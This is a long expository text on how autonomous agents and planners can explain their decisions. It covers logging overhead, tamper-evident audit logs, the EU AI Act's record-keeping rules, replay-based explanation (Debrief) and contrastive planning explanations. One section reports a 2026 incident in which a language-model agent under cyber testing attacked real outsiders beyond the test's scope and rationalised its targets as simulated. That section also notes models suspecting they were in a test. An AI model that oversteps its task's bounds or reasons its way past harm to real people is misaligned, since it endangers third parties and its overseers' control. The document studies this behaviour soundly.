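A recorder that runs outside the planner can still disturb it. In ROS 2, the usual recording tool subscribes to messages like any other component, so the sender transmits an extra copy of each one. Yu and colleagues call this disturbance the probe effect. They simulated the camera, laser and motion data of a self-driving vehicle, about 830 megabits a second, on a wired network with a capacity of 1,000 megabits a second. Without a recorder, the receiving component lost no messages. It lost 38.5% of them when a standard tool measured how often one type of message arrived, and 75.5% when the standard recorder saved everything. Over a wireless link, recording a single depth camera raised the losses from 1.8% to 41.8%. A planner that depends on those messages would be working from outdated information.

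The log may also be wrong about what the planner received. When Yu and colleagues made the network drop 10% of messages at random, the recorder and the receiving component lost about the same number, but the recorder missed only 9% of the messages that the component missed. An explanation based on this log might wrongly state that the van's planner had received a warning about an obstacle.

Their own tool, ros2probe, reads copies of the data already arriving over the network, so the sender transmits nothing extra. It caused no losses in the self-driving test, and its record of missing messages matched the component's exactly. However, it captures only data that crosses the network. It cannot read any data that components on the same computer exchange through shared memory, and a planner's rejected routes may never leave the planner.

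### Who should keep the record?

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data for accident investigators. In *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021), Winfield describes a first version for a small two-wheeled robot. The recorder must not interfere with the robot's operation, and data flows only from the robot to the recorder. Each record holds motor and infrared sensor values, the battery level and a code for the current decision, such as turning left by 40 degrees. Winfield suggests an optional field for the reason, such as "avoid obstacle right".

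A black box can store a faithful explanation only if the robot's controller provides one. Recording can also add work for the robot, even when data flows only one way. In one arrangement that Winfield considers, a program on the robot has to answer each request for data over Wi-Fi.

Several logging tools released in 2026 for software agents address a different problem, that someone might edit the log afterwards. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual method, a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and it changes if the data changes. Each log entry contains a hash of its own contents combined with the previous entry's hash. If someone alters the entry in which the van rejected Route 520, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow.

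*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that a hash-chained log entry took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for a plain one. That delay is negligible for an agent that spends tens or hundreds of milliseconds on each call to a language model. But if the planner in the calculation above wrote a hash-chained entry for every node, it would expand about 43,000 nodes a second instead of a million.

A hash chain cannot show that a log is complete. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, points out that an operator could delete an embarrassing day's entries, recompute the chain and have a file that passes every check. Zorz suggests having an outside witness regularly store the number of entries and the latest hash. This would expose a later deletion, but not an action the agent never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents another hash-chained system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

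*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on this weakness, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. An outside recorder can check whether the van took I-90, because other systems can observe the drive, but it cannot independently check the planner's statement that Route 520 would have been slower, which the explanation needs.

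### What the law requires

The EU AI Act will soon require logs for some of these systems. Under *Article 12*, systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system's operation. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI within regulated products covered by Annex I. The National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products. It also reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026.

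Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). At the rates in the GOAL experiment, an agent that ran continuously for six months would produce about 1.4 terabytes of logs if it recorded state changes and source locations, or about 100 terabytes if it recorded full snapshots.

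The Act doesn't require that much detail. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include reasons for decisions, and the article doesn't expressly require a planner to log the alternatives it rejected.

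## Can an agent explain a decision by making it again?

An agent can keep a smaller log if it records the situation in which it made each decision but not its reasons. When someone asks about a decision, the explainer replays it by recreating the situation, changing one detail and running the decision procedure again. If the choice changes, that detail was one of the reasons.

### Debrief and the simulated fighter pilot

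*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an explainer built into a simulated fighter pilot called TacAir-Soar. In a typical mission, the pilot patrols in a loop until an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot closes in, destroys it with a missile and goes back to patrolling. After a mission like this, human pilots describe the engagement and justify their main decisions in a debriefing. Debrief let people question the simulated pilot in much the same way, by choosing a type of question in a window and pointing to an event.

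Debrief could not answer by reading the pilot's rules. The pilot ran on Soar, a system for building agents that is based on a theory of human cognition and stores knowledge as if-then rules. Soar's designers deliberately prevented programs from inspecting these rules, because people also have difficulty examining how their own memory works. Johnson didn't want to rely on a trace of the rules anyway, because explanations based on such traces had tended to contain too many details of the program, such as the list updates in the explanations from Swartout's digitalis adviser.

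Debrief stored situations instead. Soar represents a situation as a set of features with values, such as whether the other aircraft is hostile. A programmer specified which features might be relevant and which kinds of decision Debrief should be able to explain, but did not have to describe how the pilot used the features. Whenever the pilot made one of these decisions, Debrief recorded the decision and every feature that had changed since the previous record. It could later rebuild the complete situation from the recorded changes.

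To explain a decision, Debrief followed roughly this procedure:

1. Rebuild the situation in which the agent made the decision.
2. Run the decision procedure on a copy of that situation, with the sensors and controls disconnected, and check that it makes the same choice.
3. Remove one feature and run it again.
4. If the choice changes, list the feature as a reason and the new choice as an alternative.
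5. Put the feature back and test the next one. If a feature turns out to matter and has features of its own, test those in the same way.

The check in step 2 is necessary because Debrief saved a situation only after the pilot had made its choice, and the chosen action might already have changed the situation by then. If the rerun produced a different choice, Debrief looked for a mixture of the saved situation and the one recorded just before it in which the pilot would make its original choice. An explanation based on such a mixture is less certain to be faithful because the pilot may never have been in exactly that situation.

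When Debrief deleted a feature, the pilot often inferred it again, so Debrief also had to check whether the feature had reappeared during the rerun. Some deletions left the pilot in a situation that made no sense, and Debrief had to distinguish the resulting breakdowns from the ordinary pauses in which Soar works on a subproblem.

### Why the pilot used its weapons

In Johnson's main example, a user asks why the pilot started using its weapons. Debrief reruns the decision in the original situation, and the pilot again chooses to use them. Soar automatically saves the result as a new rule, called a chunk. Under this rule, the pilot will use its weapons if the other aircraft is the main threat and is known to be hostile, the rules of engagement permit an attack, the pilot has chosen an interception path, and a few other details match.

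The chunk is nearly an explanation already, but it is a Soar rule, so Debrief can't read it. Debrief can only test whether the chunk applies to a given situation. It therefore removes features from the situation one by one. If the chunk still applies, the choice would be the same, and Debrief doesn't need to simulate the decision again. If the chunk no longer applies, Debrief has to run the simulation to see what the pilot would do.

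Debrief ran seven simulations of altered situations to explain the use of weapons. Two showed that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it mattered. Without the chunks, Debrief would have needed many more simulations, most of them uninformative.

The answer began with the pilot's choice of a path for the interception. It added that in a slightly different situation, the pilot might have flown towards the other aircraft to reduce the distance. The user could then ask why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement permitted an attack. Debrief found the moment when the pilot acquired this belief and tested the decision that had produced it. The reasons were that the aircraft was hostile, the pilot had identified it electronically and the surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

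These answers are probably faithful, because the same program makes the decision originally and in the reruns. However, they cannot explain why the pilot has the rules it has. Debrief could not tell a user why the rules of engagement require confirmation from a second plane, just as MYCIN could not justify its rule about tetracycline.

### What Debrief cost and what pilots thought of it

Debrief stored several hundred chunks for a typical mission, while the pilot's rules fired more than 6,000 times. Johnson concludes that storing situations is more efficient than storing a trace of every rule. The two figures count different things, so they don't measure the saving in bytes or time, but the record clearly grew more slowly than a full trace would have.

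Debrief also did less work on each question as it answered more of them. If a user asked about a second occasion when the pilot used its weapons, the chunks from the first explanation would settle most of the tests, and Debrief would simulate only the differences. Johnson reports that this made explanations faster within a mission, but left for later experiments the question of how much would carry over to the next mission.

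Debrief did some of its work after the mission, but its recording rules ran while the pilot was flying. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, in *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006), state that Debrief was tightly coupled to the agent and "hindered the agent's performance". They give no measurements, so it's unclear how large the effect was. The coupling was one reason they gave their own explainer no direct access to the agent.

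Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief during its development. According to Johnson, the trials confirmed that its explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance and building confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to question the statements in an explanation, so Johnson added the ability to explain beliefs. They didn't much mind Debrief's clumsy English, which had a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases, because they were mainly interested in how the simulated pilot reached its decisions. Johnson doesn't report any scores or how many pilots took part. Their approval is evidence that the explanations were useful and plausible, but the case for faithfulness depends on the method.

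### When removing one feature shows nothing

The method fails when a decision has two reasons and each would have been enough alone. Suppose that there is again heavy traffic on Route 520, which makes I-90 the quicker road for the delivery van, but this time the authorities have also closed the Route 520 bridge to vans because of high winds. Here is what the van would do in each version of the situation:

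| Traffic on Route 520 | Wind closure | Van's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Yes | I-90 |
| Light | Yes | I-90 |
| Heavy | No | I-90 |
| Light | No | Route 520 |

The first row shows what happened. An explainer that removes one feature at a time tests only the next two rows, and the van still takes I-90 in both. It would report that neither the traffic nor the wind mattered, and the van would seem to have taken the longer road for no reason.

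Removing features in pairs would solve this problem. A situation with 30 features has 435 pairs, and at half a second per replay the explainer could test them all in under four minutes. But a decision may have three or four sufficient reasons, and testing every combination of 30 features would take 17 years.

Even the full table doesn't show which reason the planner acted on. Many planners would delete a closed bridge from the map before they started searching. Such a planner would never calculate how long Route 520 would take, so the traffic would play no part in its choice. "Either the traffic or the closure would have been enough" is still true of what the choice depended on, but to find out what the planner did, an engineer would need a log entry such as "Route 520: removed, closed to vans".

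### Absences, chance, time limits and learning

Sometimes an agent makes a decision because something is missing. The simulated pilot might fire because there is no friendly aircraft near the target. An explainer that only removes features can't test that reason, because it would have to add an aircraft. Johnson acknowledges that Debrief may overlook such reasons. Soar programmers already had a partial solution. They gave missing information an explicit value, "unknown", which Debrief can test like any other value. This works only for absences that a programmer anticipated.

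The explainer also has to decide what to put in place of a feature it removes. If it deletes the van's traffic report, the planner might assume empty roads or average traffic, and the two assumptions could lead to different routes. When the feature is a number, trying several values is more informative. The van would switch to Route 520 if that route took less than the 25 minutes that I-90 takes, and a customer may find that threshold more useful than being told that traffic was a factor.

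Random choices can spoil a rerun of a GOAL agent, and they can also produce false reasons. Suppose two routes take exactly 25 minutes and the planner picks one at random. It will pick the other route in half of all reruns, even if nothing has changed. If the explainer has removed the parcel's weight in one of those reruns, it will wrongly list weight as a reason. The agent can prevent this by recording the random numbers it used. Otherwise, the explainer has to rerun the decision many times with and without the weight and compare how often the agent picks each route. Rerunning a whole mission is harder than rerunning one decision, because the environment varies too. Taylor and colleagues found military simulations very difficult to reproduce, partly because of subtle differences in timing, and used a recorded mission in their user study.

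Many planners search until a deadline, so their choices depend on the speed of the computer. Suppose the van's planner has half a second and runs out of time before it considers the best route. If an engineer replays the decision on a faster computer, the planner may find that route and choose it. The check in step 2 would reveal the discrepancy, and the engineer could avoid it by limiting the replay to the number of nodes the planner originally expanded. However, removing a feature can also change how far the search gets. If the explainer removes ten parcels from the van's load, the planner may choose a different route only because the smaller problem left it time to consider more routes.

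Finally, the agent may have learned something since it made the decision. If the van's planner learns the usual delay on each road and updates its estimates every night, a replay in December of a decision from June will use December's estimates. The explainer would then give the reasons of a slightly different agent. A faithful replay needs a copy of the planner as it was in June, including everything it had learned by then, which may take up far more space than the record of the situation.

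### Asking a robot why it can't do something

Whether an explainer needs to rerun the agent depends on both the question and the log. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a robot design in which a BDI agent makes the main decisions and an explainer works beside it. Both receive all the robot's information, and the explainer stores sensor readings, the beliefs the agent derived from them, and which plan the agent selected and why.

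In their example, a rover patrols a store of radioactive waste and measures radiation at a series of waypoints. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, the rover detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer can find the answer in its stored information. Debrief had to rerun the pilot's decisions to answer such questions, because it stored the situations without the reasons.

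A nuclear inspector might instead ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" The rover has never tried to go there, so the log has no record of it. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a "dry run", in which the explainer gives the agent the instruction and triggers its reasoning cycle. The agent finds no plan that it may carry out, and the explainer reports that waypoint X is too close to a drum of waste. The explainer has to identify which plan the question refers to, and designers would probably have to modify the agent so that it can evaluate that plan on request and report which condition failed.

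The dry run would let inspectors test whether a robot obeys its safety rules, but the robot must be unable to act on the instruction during the test. If a programmer has forgotten the rule about drums, the agent will find no rule against going to waypoint X, and a rover with its motors connected might set off. Debrief avoided this danger by disconnecting the controls during a replay. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest asking such questions in a simulated environment before engineers install the agent in the robot, but they also say an inspector could use the dry run on a finished robot.

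A dry run tests one instruction in one situation. To check a safety rule in every situation the agent's program allows for, Luckcuck and colleagues point to model checking, in which software works through all the possible runs of a program. Engineers do this before the robot starts work, so it doesn't slow the robot down. But the rule has to be written in formal logic, while an inspector could question the explainer in much plainer language.

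The architecture has not been implemented, so no one has measured how long a dry run takes or whether it would delay a rover that was busy patrolling. Luckcuck and colleagues name building it as their main future work. A dry run may need only one reasoning cycle for a BDI agent with a library of ready-made plans, but a planner that searches would have to produce a new plan for each question.

### Replaying a language model's decision

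In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used replay to investigate a language-model agent. AISI had been testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had deliberately been given internet access and that its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had no connection with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

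During the attack, the model described its targets as "personas", as if they were simulated characters in the exercise. This suggests that the model may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody real was involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by giving the model evidence that the maintainer was real and seeing whether it still attacked.

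The harness made this fairly easy. When an agent works on a long task, its text eventually becomes too long for the model to process, and the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues produced a summary of the work up to just before a key step in the attack. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then made as many as 16 further edits. In each edit, they implied or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the model was using the real internet. The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns. Another program generated fake results for its tool calls, so nothing it did reached the internet.

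They ran the model 25 times with each even number of further edits from zero to 16, for a total of 225 runs. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. From about four edits onward, it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet in all 25 runs with 16 edits, it continued the attack or prepared a further one.

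When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. They find it worrying that the instruction didn't always work. Replaying the decision this way also shows that the choice depended heavily on an explicit prohibition, while evidence that the maintainer was real made no visible difference. Six of the seven models in their main comparison, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

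The model's belief about the maintainer may still have played a part. In a further test with all 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues questioned the model after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to have been the cause. Another model reviewed the tool results and judged that they counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and in favour of one in only one run. Johnson's pilot similarly tended to restore beliefs that Debrief had deleted. The edits may have changed what the model said about the maintainer at the start of a run without preventing it from returning to its old conclusion later.

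The experiment also differs from Debrief's in other ways that affect what it can show. Järviniemi and colleagues chose the edits at random for each run, so they measured the effect of more evidence, not of any particular fact. Even the version with no further edits was not an exact replay, because they had already reworded the summary. The summary also contained the plan the model was following, and the model may have continued mainly because it had already started. Chance is less of a concern, although 25 runs can't rule out an occasional refusal. A model that attacked 90% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of attacking in all 25 runs.

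A language model may also detect that it is in a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their main analysis because it so often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of runs, so such suspicion probably doesn't explain its behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. They compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They hypothesize that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was wrong. Replaying the incident can't test that hypothesis, because a test would require changing how the model was trained, and they had no detailed information about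 the training.

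## How can a separate module answer "why not?" by questioning the planner?

The customer in the delivery van wants to know what would have been wrong with taking Route 520. A separate module can find out by making the planner produce a plan that uses Route 520 and comparing it with the plan the van followed. Unlike replay, which changes the situation to show what the agent would have chosen instead, this method keeps the situation the same and changes the plan.

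Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) describe an early module of this kind in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*. They argue that retelling the planning algorithm's steps in plain English would not help users much. In their view, a plan is justified by being at least as good as the one the user had in mind. Cashmore and colleagues developed this idea in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, and Krarup and colleagues extended and tested it in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*.

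### Turning a question into a constraint

The module is a wrapper, meaning software that calls the planner without altering it. It works in six steps:

1. The module takes in the planning problem, the plan and the user's question.
2. It turns the question into a constraint and adds this to a copy of the problem.
3. The original planner solves the altered problem, which yields a hypothetical plan.
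4. The module checks the hypothetical plan against the original problem.
5. It shows the two plans with their costs and highlights the actions that differ.
6. The user either stops or asks another question, about the original plan or a hypothetical one.

People who use planners for dangerous work, such as drilling oil wells, may have good reason to trust their own planner and model, the description of what each action requires and does. They have less reason to trust an explanation from a different planner or model. Step 2 changes the model, so step 4 must check that the original model allows the hypothetical plan.

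To find out what people ask, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants animations of three plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 151 belonged to seven types:

| Question | Constraint on the hypothetical plan | Times asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan include action A? | Leave out A | 75 |
| Why do A at this point, and not B? | Do B at this point | 35 |
| Why doesn't the plan include A? | Include A | 17 |
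| Why do A before B? | Do A after B | 10 |
| Why do A outside this period? | Do A only within the period | 6 |
| Why do A at this time? | Do A at least so much earlier or later | 6 |
| Why not do A during this period? | Do A at least once in the period | 2 |

For two of the animations, participants were told to ask only about decisions in the plan, which probably affected the result. However, 65 of the 67 questions about the other animation were also "why" questions. Participants often didn't state the foil. For the most common type of question, the researchers took the foil to be a plan without the action.

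The planning language that Krarup and colleagues used has no direct way to require that a plan include a particular action, so the module adds new facts to the planning problem. To make a robot load a pallet, it gives the loading action an extra effect, the fact "the robot has loaded the pallet", and adds that fact to the goal. To forbid the action, it makes "the robot has not loaded the pallet" true at the start, has the action delete this fact, and requires the fact to be true at the end. To replace an action at a particular point, the module works out what the situation would be just after the suggested action and has the planner continue from there.

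### Two robots in a warehouse

Cashmore and colleagues give the example of a warehouse with six shelves in a ring. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Two robots, Jerry and Tom, start at shelves 3 and 5. A robot must scan a shelf before either robot can put a pallet there, and a robot can't scan while carrying a pallet. The robots can't occupy the same place at once. The fewer minutes a plan takes, the better it is.

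The best plan has a cost of 20.003. Tom scans shelf 6, drives to shelf 1, scans it, and moves to shelf 2 to get out of the way. Jerry takes pallet 1 to shelf 6, unloads it, and takes pallet 2 to shelf 1.

This plan looks odd because Tom drives from shelf 6 to shelf 1 without taking the pallet that has to make the same trip. The user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. The module replaces Tom's drive with loading pallet 2, and the planner continues from there. The hypothetical plan costs 23.504, so the original plan seems to have been right.

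But in the hypothetical plan, Tom loads pallet 2 and immediately puts it back on shelf 6. The robots then carry on as before, and Jerry delivers both pallets. The extra 3.5 minutes are the 2 minutes Tom spends loading and the 1.5 he spends unloading. The constraint only required Tom to load the pallet, so the user still doesn't know what would happen if Tom delivered it.

The user therefore asks a second question, which forces Tom to unload pallet 2 at shelf 1. In the new plan, Tom scans shelf 1, goes back for the pallet and delivers it, while Jerry delivers only pallet 1. This plan takes 21.505 minutes, about a minute and a half longer than the original. Tom has to go back because neither robot had scanned shelf 1 when Tom first left shelf 6, and Tom couldn't have scanned it with a pallet on board. The user probably needed to be told that rule, but the module only shows the two plans, so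 the user has to work it out.

The figure of 21.505 also depends on a questionable detail. Tom drives away from shelf 6 a thousandth of a minute after starting a scan that takes a whole minute. In the 2021 paper, the figure for the same sequence of actions is 23.502, because Tom stays until each shelf is ready. Presumably the 2019 model didn't require a robot to stay at a shelf while scanning it. The check in step 4 can't detect such a mistake, since it relies on the same model.

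### Why it is hard to make an action matter

The module can force a suggested action to occur by adding one invented fact to the goal. But the action is useful only if a later action needs its effects and itself contributes to the goal. Cashmore and colleagues suggest checking each hypothetical plan for redundant actions and continuing the search if the suggested action is redundant. They suspect that no constraint could guarantee in advance that an action would be useful.

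Krarup and colleagues found a partial solution that marks facts. The suggested action marks every fact it makes true. Any action that relies on a marked fact marks its own effects too, and at least one goal must end up marked. This ensures that a chain of causes leads from the suggested action to a goal.

They tested it on the question of why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, which neither pallet needs. With the simple constraint, Tom makes a detour to prepare the shelf, then returns to the original task, and the plan has a cost of 23.004. With marking, the cost rises to 29.003 because Tom prepares shelf 4, fetches pallet 1, puts it down on shelf 4, picks it up again and takes it to shelf 6. The preparation is now necessary for putting the pallet down there, but putting it down is pointless, and the plan would still work without all three of the preparation, the unloading and the reloading. To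 rule out such detours, the module would have to look for groups of actions that are redundant together, forbid them and plan again, perhaps many times. It might also find that the suggested action has no useful role in any plan.

Another difficulty is deciding how much of the original plan to keep. In an example from Borgo and colleagues, two drivers deliver two packages in separate trucks. The user wants a plan that needs only one truck, so suggests loading the second package into the first truck. If the planner starts again from the beginning, it swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. If it continues from the moment of the suggestion, one truck delivers both packages, but everything before that moment stays fixed. In a variant where one driver starts far away, that driver still walks for 60 time units to reach the trucks, although the other driver could do the whole job, and the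 plan takes 186 units. Replanning the parts before and after the suggested action separately reduces this to 104, but the planner may then change the circumstances that the user was asking about.

### What an answer costs

Krarup and colleagues measured planning times on 12 problems from planning competitions, four from each of three domains: scheduling work for astronauts on the International Space Station, moving and stacking crates, and carrying passengers in lifts. They generated ten random questions of each type for each problem, 840 in total. The planner, POPF, had three minutes to solve each altered problem, or six minutes for one hard crate problem.

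For every problem, the median increase in the time needed to find a first plan was less than 4 seconds. This comes on top of the original planning time, so the user waits for roughly one complete run of the planner. That wait is short when planning takes a fraction of a second, as it did for most of these problems. The hard crate problem originally took 245 seconds, and its altered versions typically took about a minute less, so the user still waited about three minutes. Results for this problem also varied the most, with one question adding 117 seconds and another cutting the planning time to almost nothing.

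The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions, and the medians exclude these. Questions that forbid an action had the most failures, 30 out of 120, and were the type people in the first study asked most often. Most of these failures involved small astronaut problems, where a plan may have only a dozen actions and forbidding one can make the goal unreachable. Random questions may also be stranger than the ones people would ask.

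Users often ask several questions in a row, each adding a constraint to the previous ones. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to 12 random constraints to each of 30 problems and gave the planner five minutes for each attempt. It could still solve 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints, but it failed on three others by the fifth constraint. Planning times didn't usually rise steadily as constraints were added. When the planner failed, the cause tended to be one particularly difficult constraint.

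All this work happens after someone asks a question, so if nobody asks, the only overhead is storing the problem and the plan. When planning has a tight deadline and questions are rare, this is a big advantage over logging.

The delay can still cause harm if questions arrive while the agent is working. Suppose the van has one processor and a customer asks about Route 520 just as a crash closes I-90. Working out the answer and a new route at the same time would slow both. For a problem as hard as the crate one, answering five questions at three minutes each would keep the processor busy for 15 minutes. The van's designer can prioritize driving and make the customer wait, or send the question to another computer, which would need a copy of the problem as it stood when the van set off.

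### Worse, better or not found

If the customer asks why not Route 520, the module forces the planner to use it and reports that the trip would have taken 40 minutes instead of 25. This is a good reason to prefer I-90, but the module would give the same answer if the planner had run out of time before it evaluated Route 520. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't directly answer questions about the planning process because it doesn't depend on how the planner works.

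The comparison proves more if the planner always finds the best plan. Every plan that satisfies the added constraint also solves the original problem, so the best constrained plan can't be better than the best unconstrained one. The difference between these two plans is exactly how much worse the user's suggestion makes the result. But planners that handle time and numerical quantities usually find a good plan rather than the best one. If the hypothetical plan takes 40 minutes, another plan that follows the suggestion may take only 20, so the module has shown only that the planner found nothing better.

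Sometimes the hypothetical plan is better than the original. This happened repeatedly with the harder problems in the experiment, even though the questions were random. In the most extreme case, replacing one action shortened a plan for the hard crate problem from 256 time units to 171. A constraint can help by keeping the planner out of a part of the search that looks promising but doesn't lead to a good plan.

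In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) reports similar results for systems in which quantities such as speed change continuously between actions. One planner produced a 32-second plan for driving a car a set distance. When Sarwar asked why a certain action didn't come later, the same planner found an 18-second plan with the same number of actions.

In such cases the truthful answer to "why not?" is that the planner failed to find the better plan. Borgo and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because users who know the work well can improve plans by questioning them. This only works if they ask before the agent acts. A customer who asks during the drive may learn about a faster route that the van can no longer take.

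### Did the comparisons help users?

Krarup and colleagues also tested the module on 20 volunteers, many of them engineers, software developers or researchers, who used it to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the original and hypothetical plans with the differences and costs highlighted. The other ten saw the same kinds of plans side by side without highlighting. The first group asked 5.1 questions on average and spent 24 minutes on the task, while the second group asked 3.7 questions and spent 21 minutes.

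The volunteers then rated their satisfaction with the explanations on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 with highlighting and 3 without. Krarup and colleagues report a highly significant difference (t = 5.57, p = 0.0000001), but with 20 independent observations, that value of t would give a p of about 0.00003. They evidently counted each person's several ratings as independent, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The study shows that highlighting helped, but because both groups received hypothetical plans, it doesn't show whether those plans are better than some other explanation or none. It also didn't test whether people understood the plan.

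In written comments, several people said the comparisons were useful but wanted more. One asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". Others wanted an explanation in sentences or a picture of what the robots were doing. Krarup and colleagues suggest adding causal links to the comparison, so the module could report which action had to replace the one the user removed.

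### When no plan exists

If the planner finds no plan that satisfies the constraint, Krarup and colleagues' module reports the failure without explaining it. The user can't tell whether the suggestion was impossible or the planner ran out of time. For hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuous change, no algorithm can determine in every case whether such a plan exists.

Sarwar used a verification tool to prove that no plan up to a certain number of steps met a new condition. In one question about the car, the condition was that the plan use a certain action fewer times. The planner had found the original plan in about 0.03 seconds. Proving that no plan of up to 10 steps met the new condition took 9 minutes, and 13 steps took 67 minutes. For longer plans, the tool hadn't finished after 48 hours. An agent could hardly do this while a customer waited, and the proof wouldn't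 rule out a longer plan.

Such a proof also doesn't show the user what the obstacle is. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) presents a method that looks for waypoints, the intermediate stages that every route to the goal has to pass through, and reports the first one the system can't reach. For example, if an electric van has to cross a bridge and then climb a hill to reach a customer, the user might learn that the battery can't get the van to the top of the hill, which is much more useful than "no plan found".

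Another approach is to explain which goals conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler et al., 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so no plan can include both. This pair is a minimal conflict, because removing either goal resolves it. The system names the conflict when the parent asks why the task is impossible, and if the parent asks how to find time to cook, it answers that the match would have to be dropped. This explanation proves more than a single hypothetical plan could, because it applies to every plan the model allows. But the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals, and one task with 19 goals had 224.

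Fouilhé and colleagues used language models to translate users' questions into a formal language and the results back into English, while conventional algorithms did the planning and found the conflicts. They tested this on 131 people, who had up to 15 minutes to choose the most valuable set of compatible goals from those 19. The 66 who could ask questions in their own words scored an average of 20.8 points out of 27, and the 65 who chose from a fixed list of questions scored 20.5. The difference was not significant, but those who used the language models rated the explanations as more helpful.

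The translation introduces a new source of error. In a sample of 100 questions, the language model correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91. Most of its mistakes were unnecessary requests for clarification or replies given without the formal analysis they required. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether the English summaries matched the formal results, so a user could receive a wrong explanation even when the algorithms had found the right conflict.

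## What happens when a separate explainer builds its own account?

An explainer can use its own knowledge to work out why a decision makes sense and offer that account as the explanation, without reading the planner's log or rerunning the planner. This leaves the planner free to plan and often produces clearer answers, but the account may have little to do with how the planner made its decision.

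### A second route to the same conclusion

Wick and Thompson proposed this approach for expert systems in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) and developed it in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). Like Swartout, they thought that traces served users poorly. A good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning and add information that supports the result. They therefore treated explanation as a problem in its own right and gave it to a second problem solver with its own knowledge of the subject.

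Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, compares this with what human experts do. An expert who has solved a problem remembers only some of the steps. When asked for reasons, the expert combines those memories with other knowledge, such as facts from textbooks, into an account that makes sense. Wick suggests that this freedom may partly explain why human explanations are so good. But an expert who fills gaps this way may describe how one ought to solve the problem, which isn't necessarily how they solved it.

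Wick and Thompson's prototype was called REX. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, and Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, describe how it worked:

1. The expert system solves the problem and supplies clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selects the clues that the explainer will receive.
3. The explainer searches its own knowledge for a chain of causes that leads from the facts of the case to the system's conclusion.
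4. Another module translates the chain into English.

REX could follow the expert system's trace more or less closely, depending on the audience. A loose account can give the wrong reason. Suppose an explainer for the delivery van receives only the traffic report and the chosen road. It can easily attribute the choice of I-90 to the jam on the Route 520 bridge, even if the planner ran out of time before it evaluated Route 520. If the explainer also receives the fact that the planner never evaluated Route 520, it could give the real reason. But the planner has to record that fact, so a more faithful account brings back some of the overhead of keeping a log.

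### Does a reconstructed explanation deceive the user?

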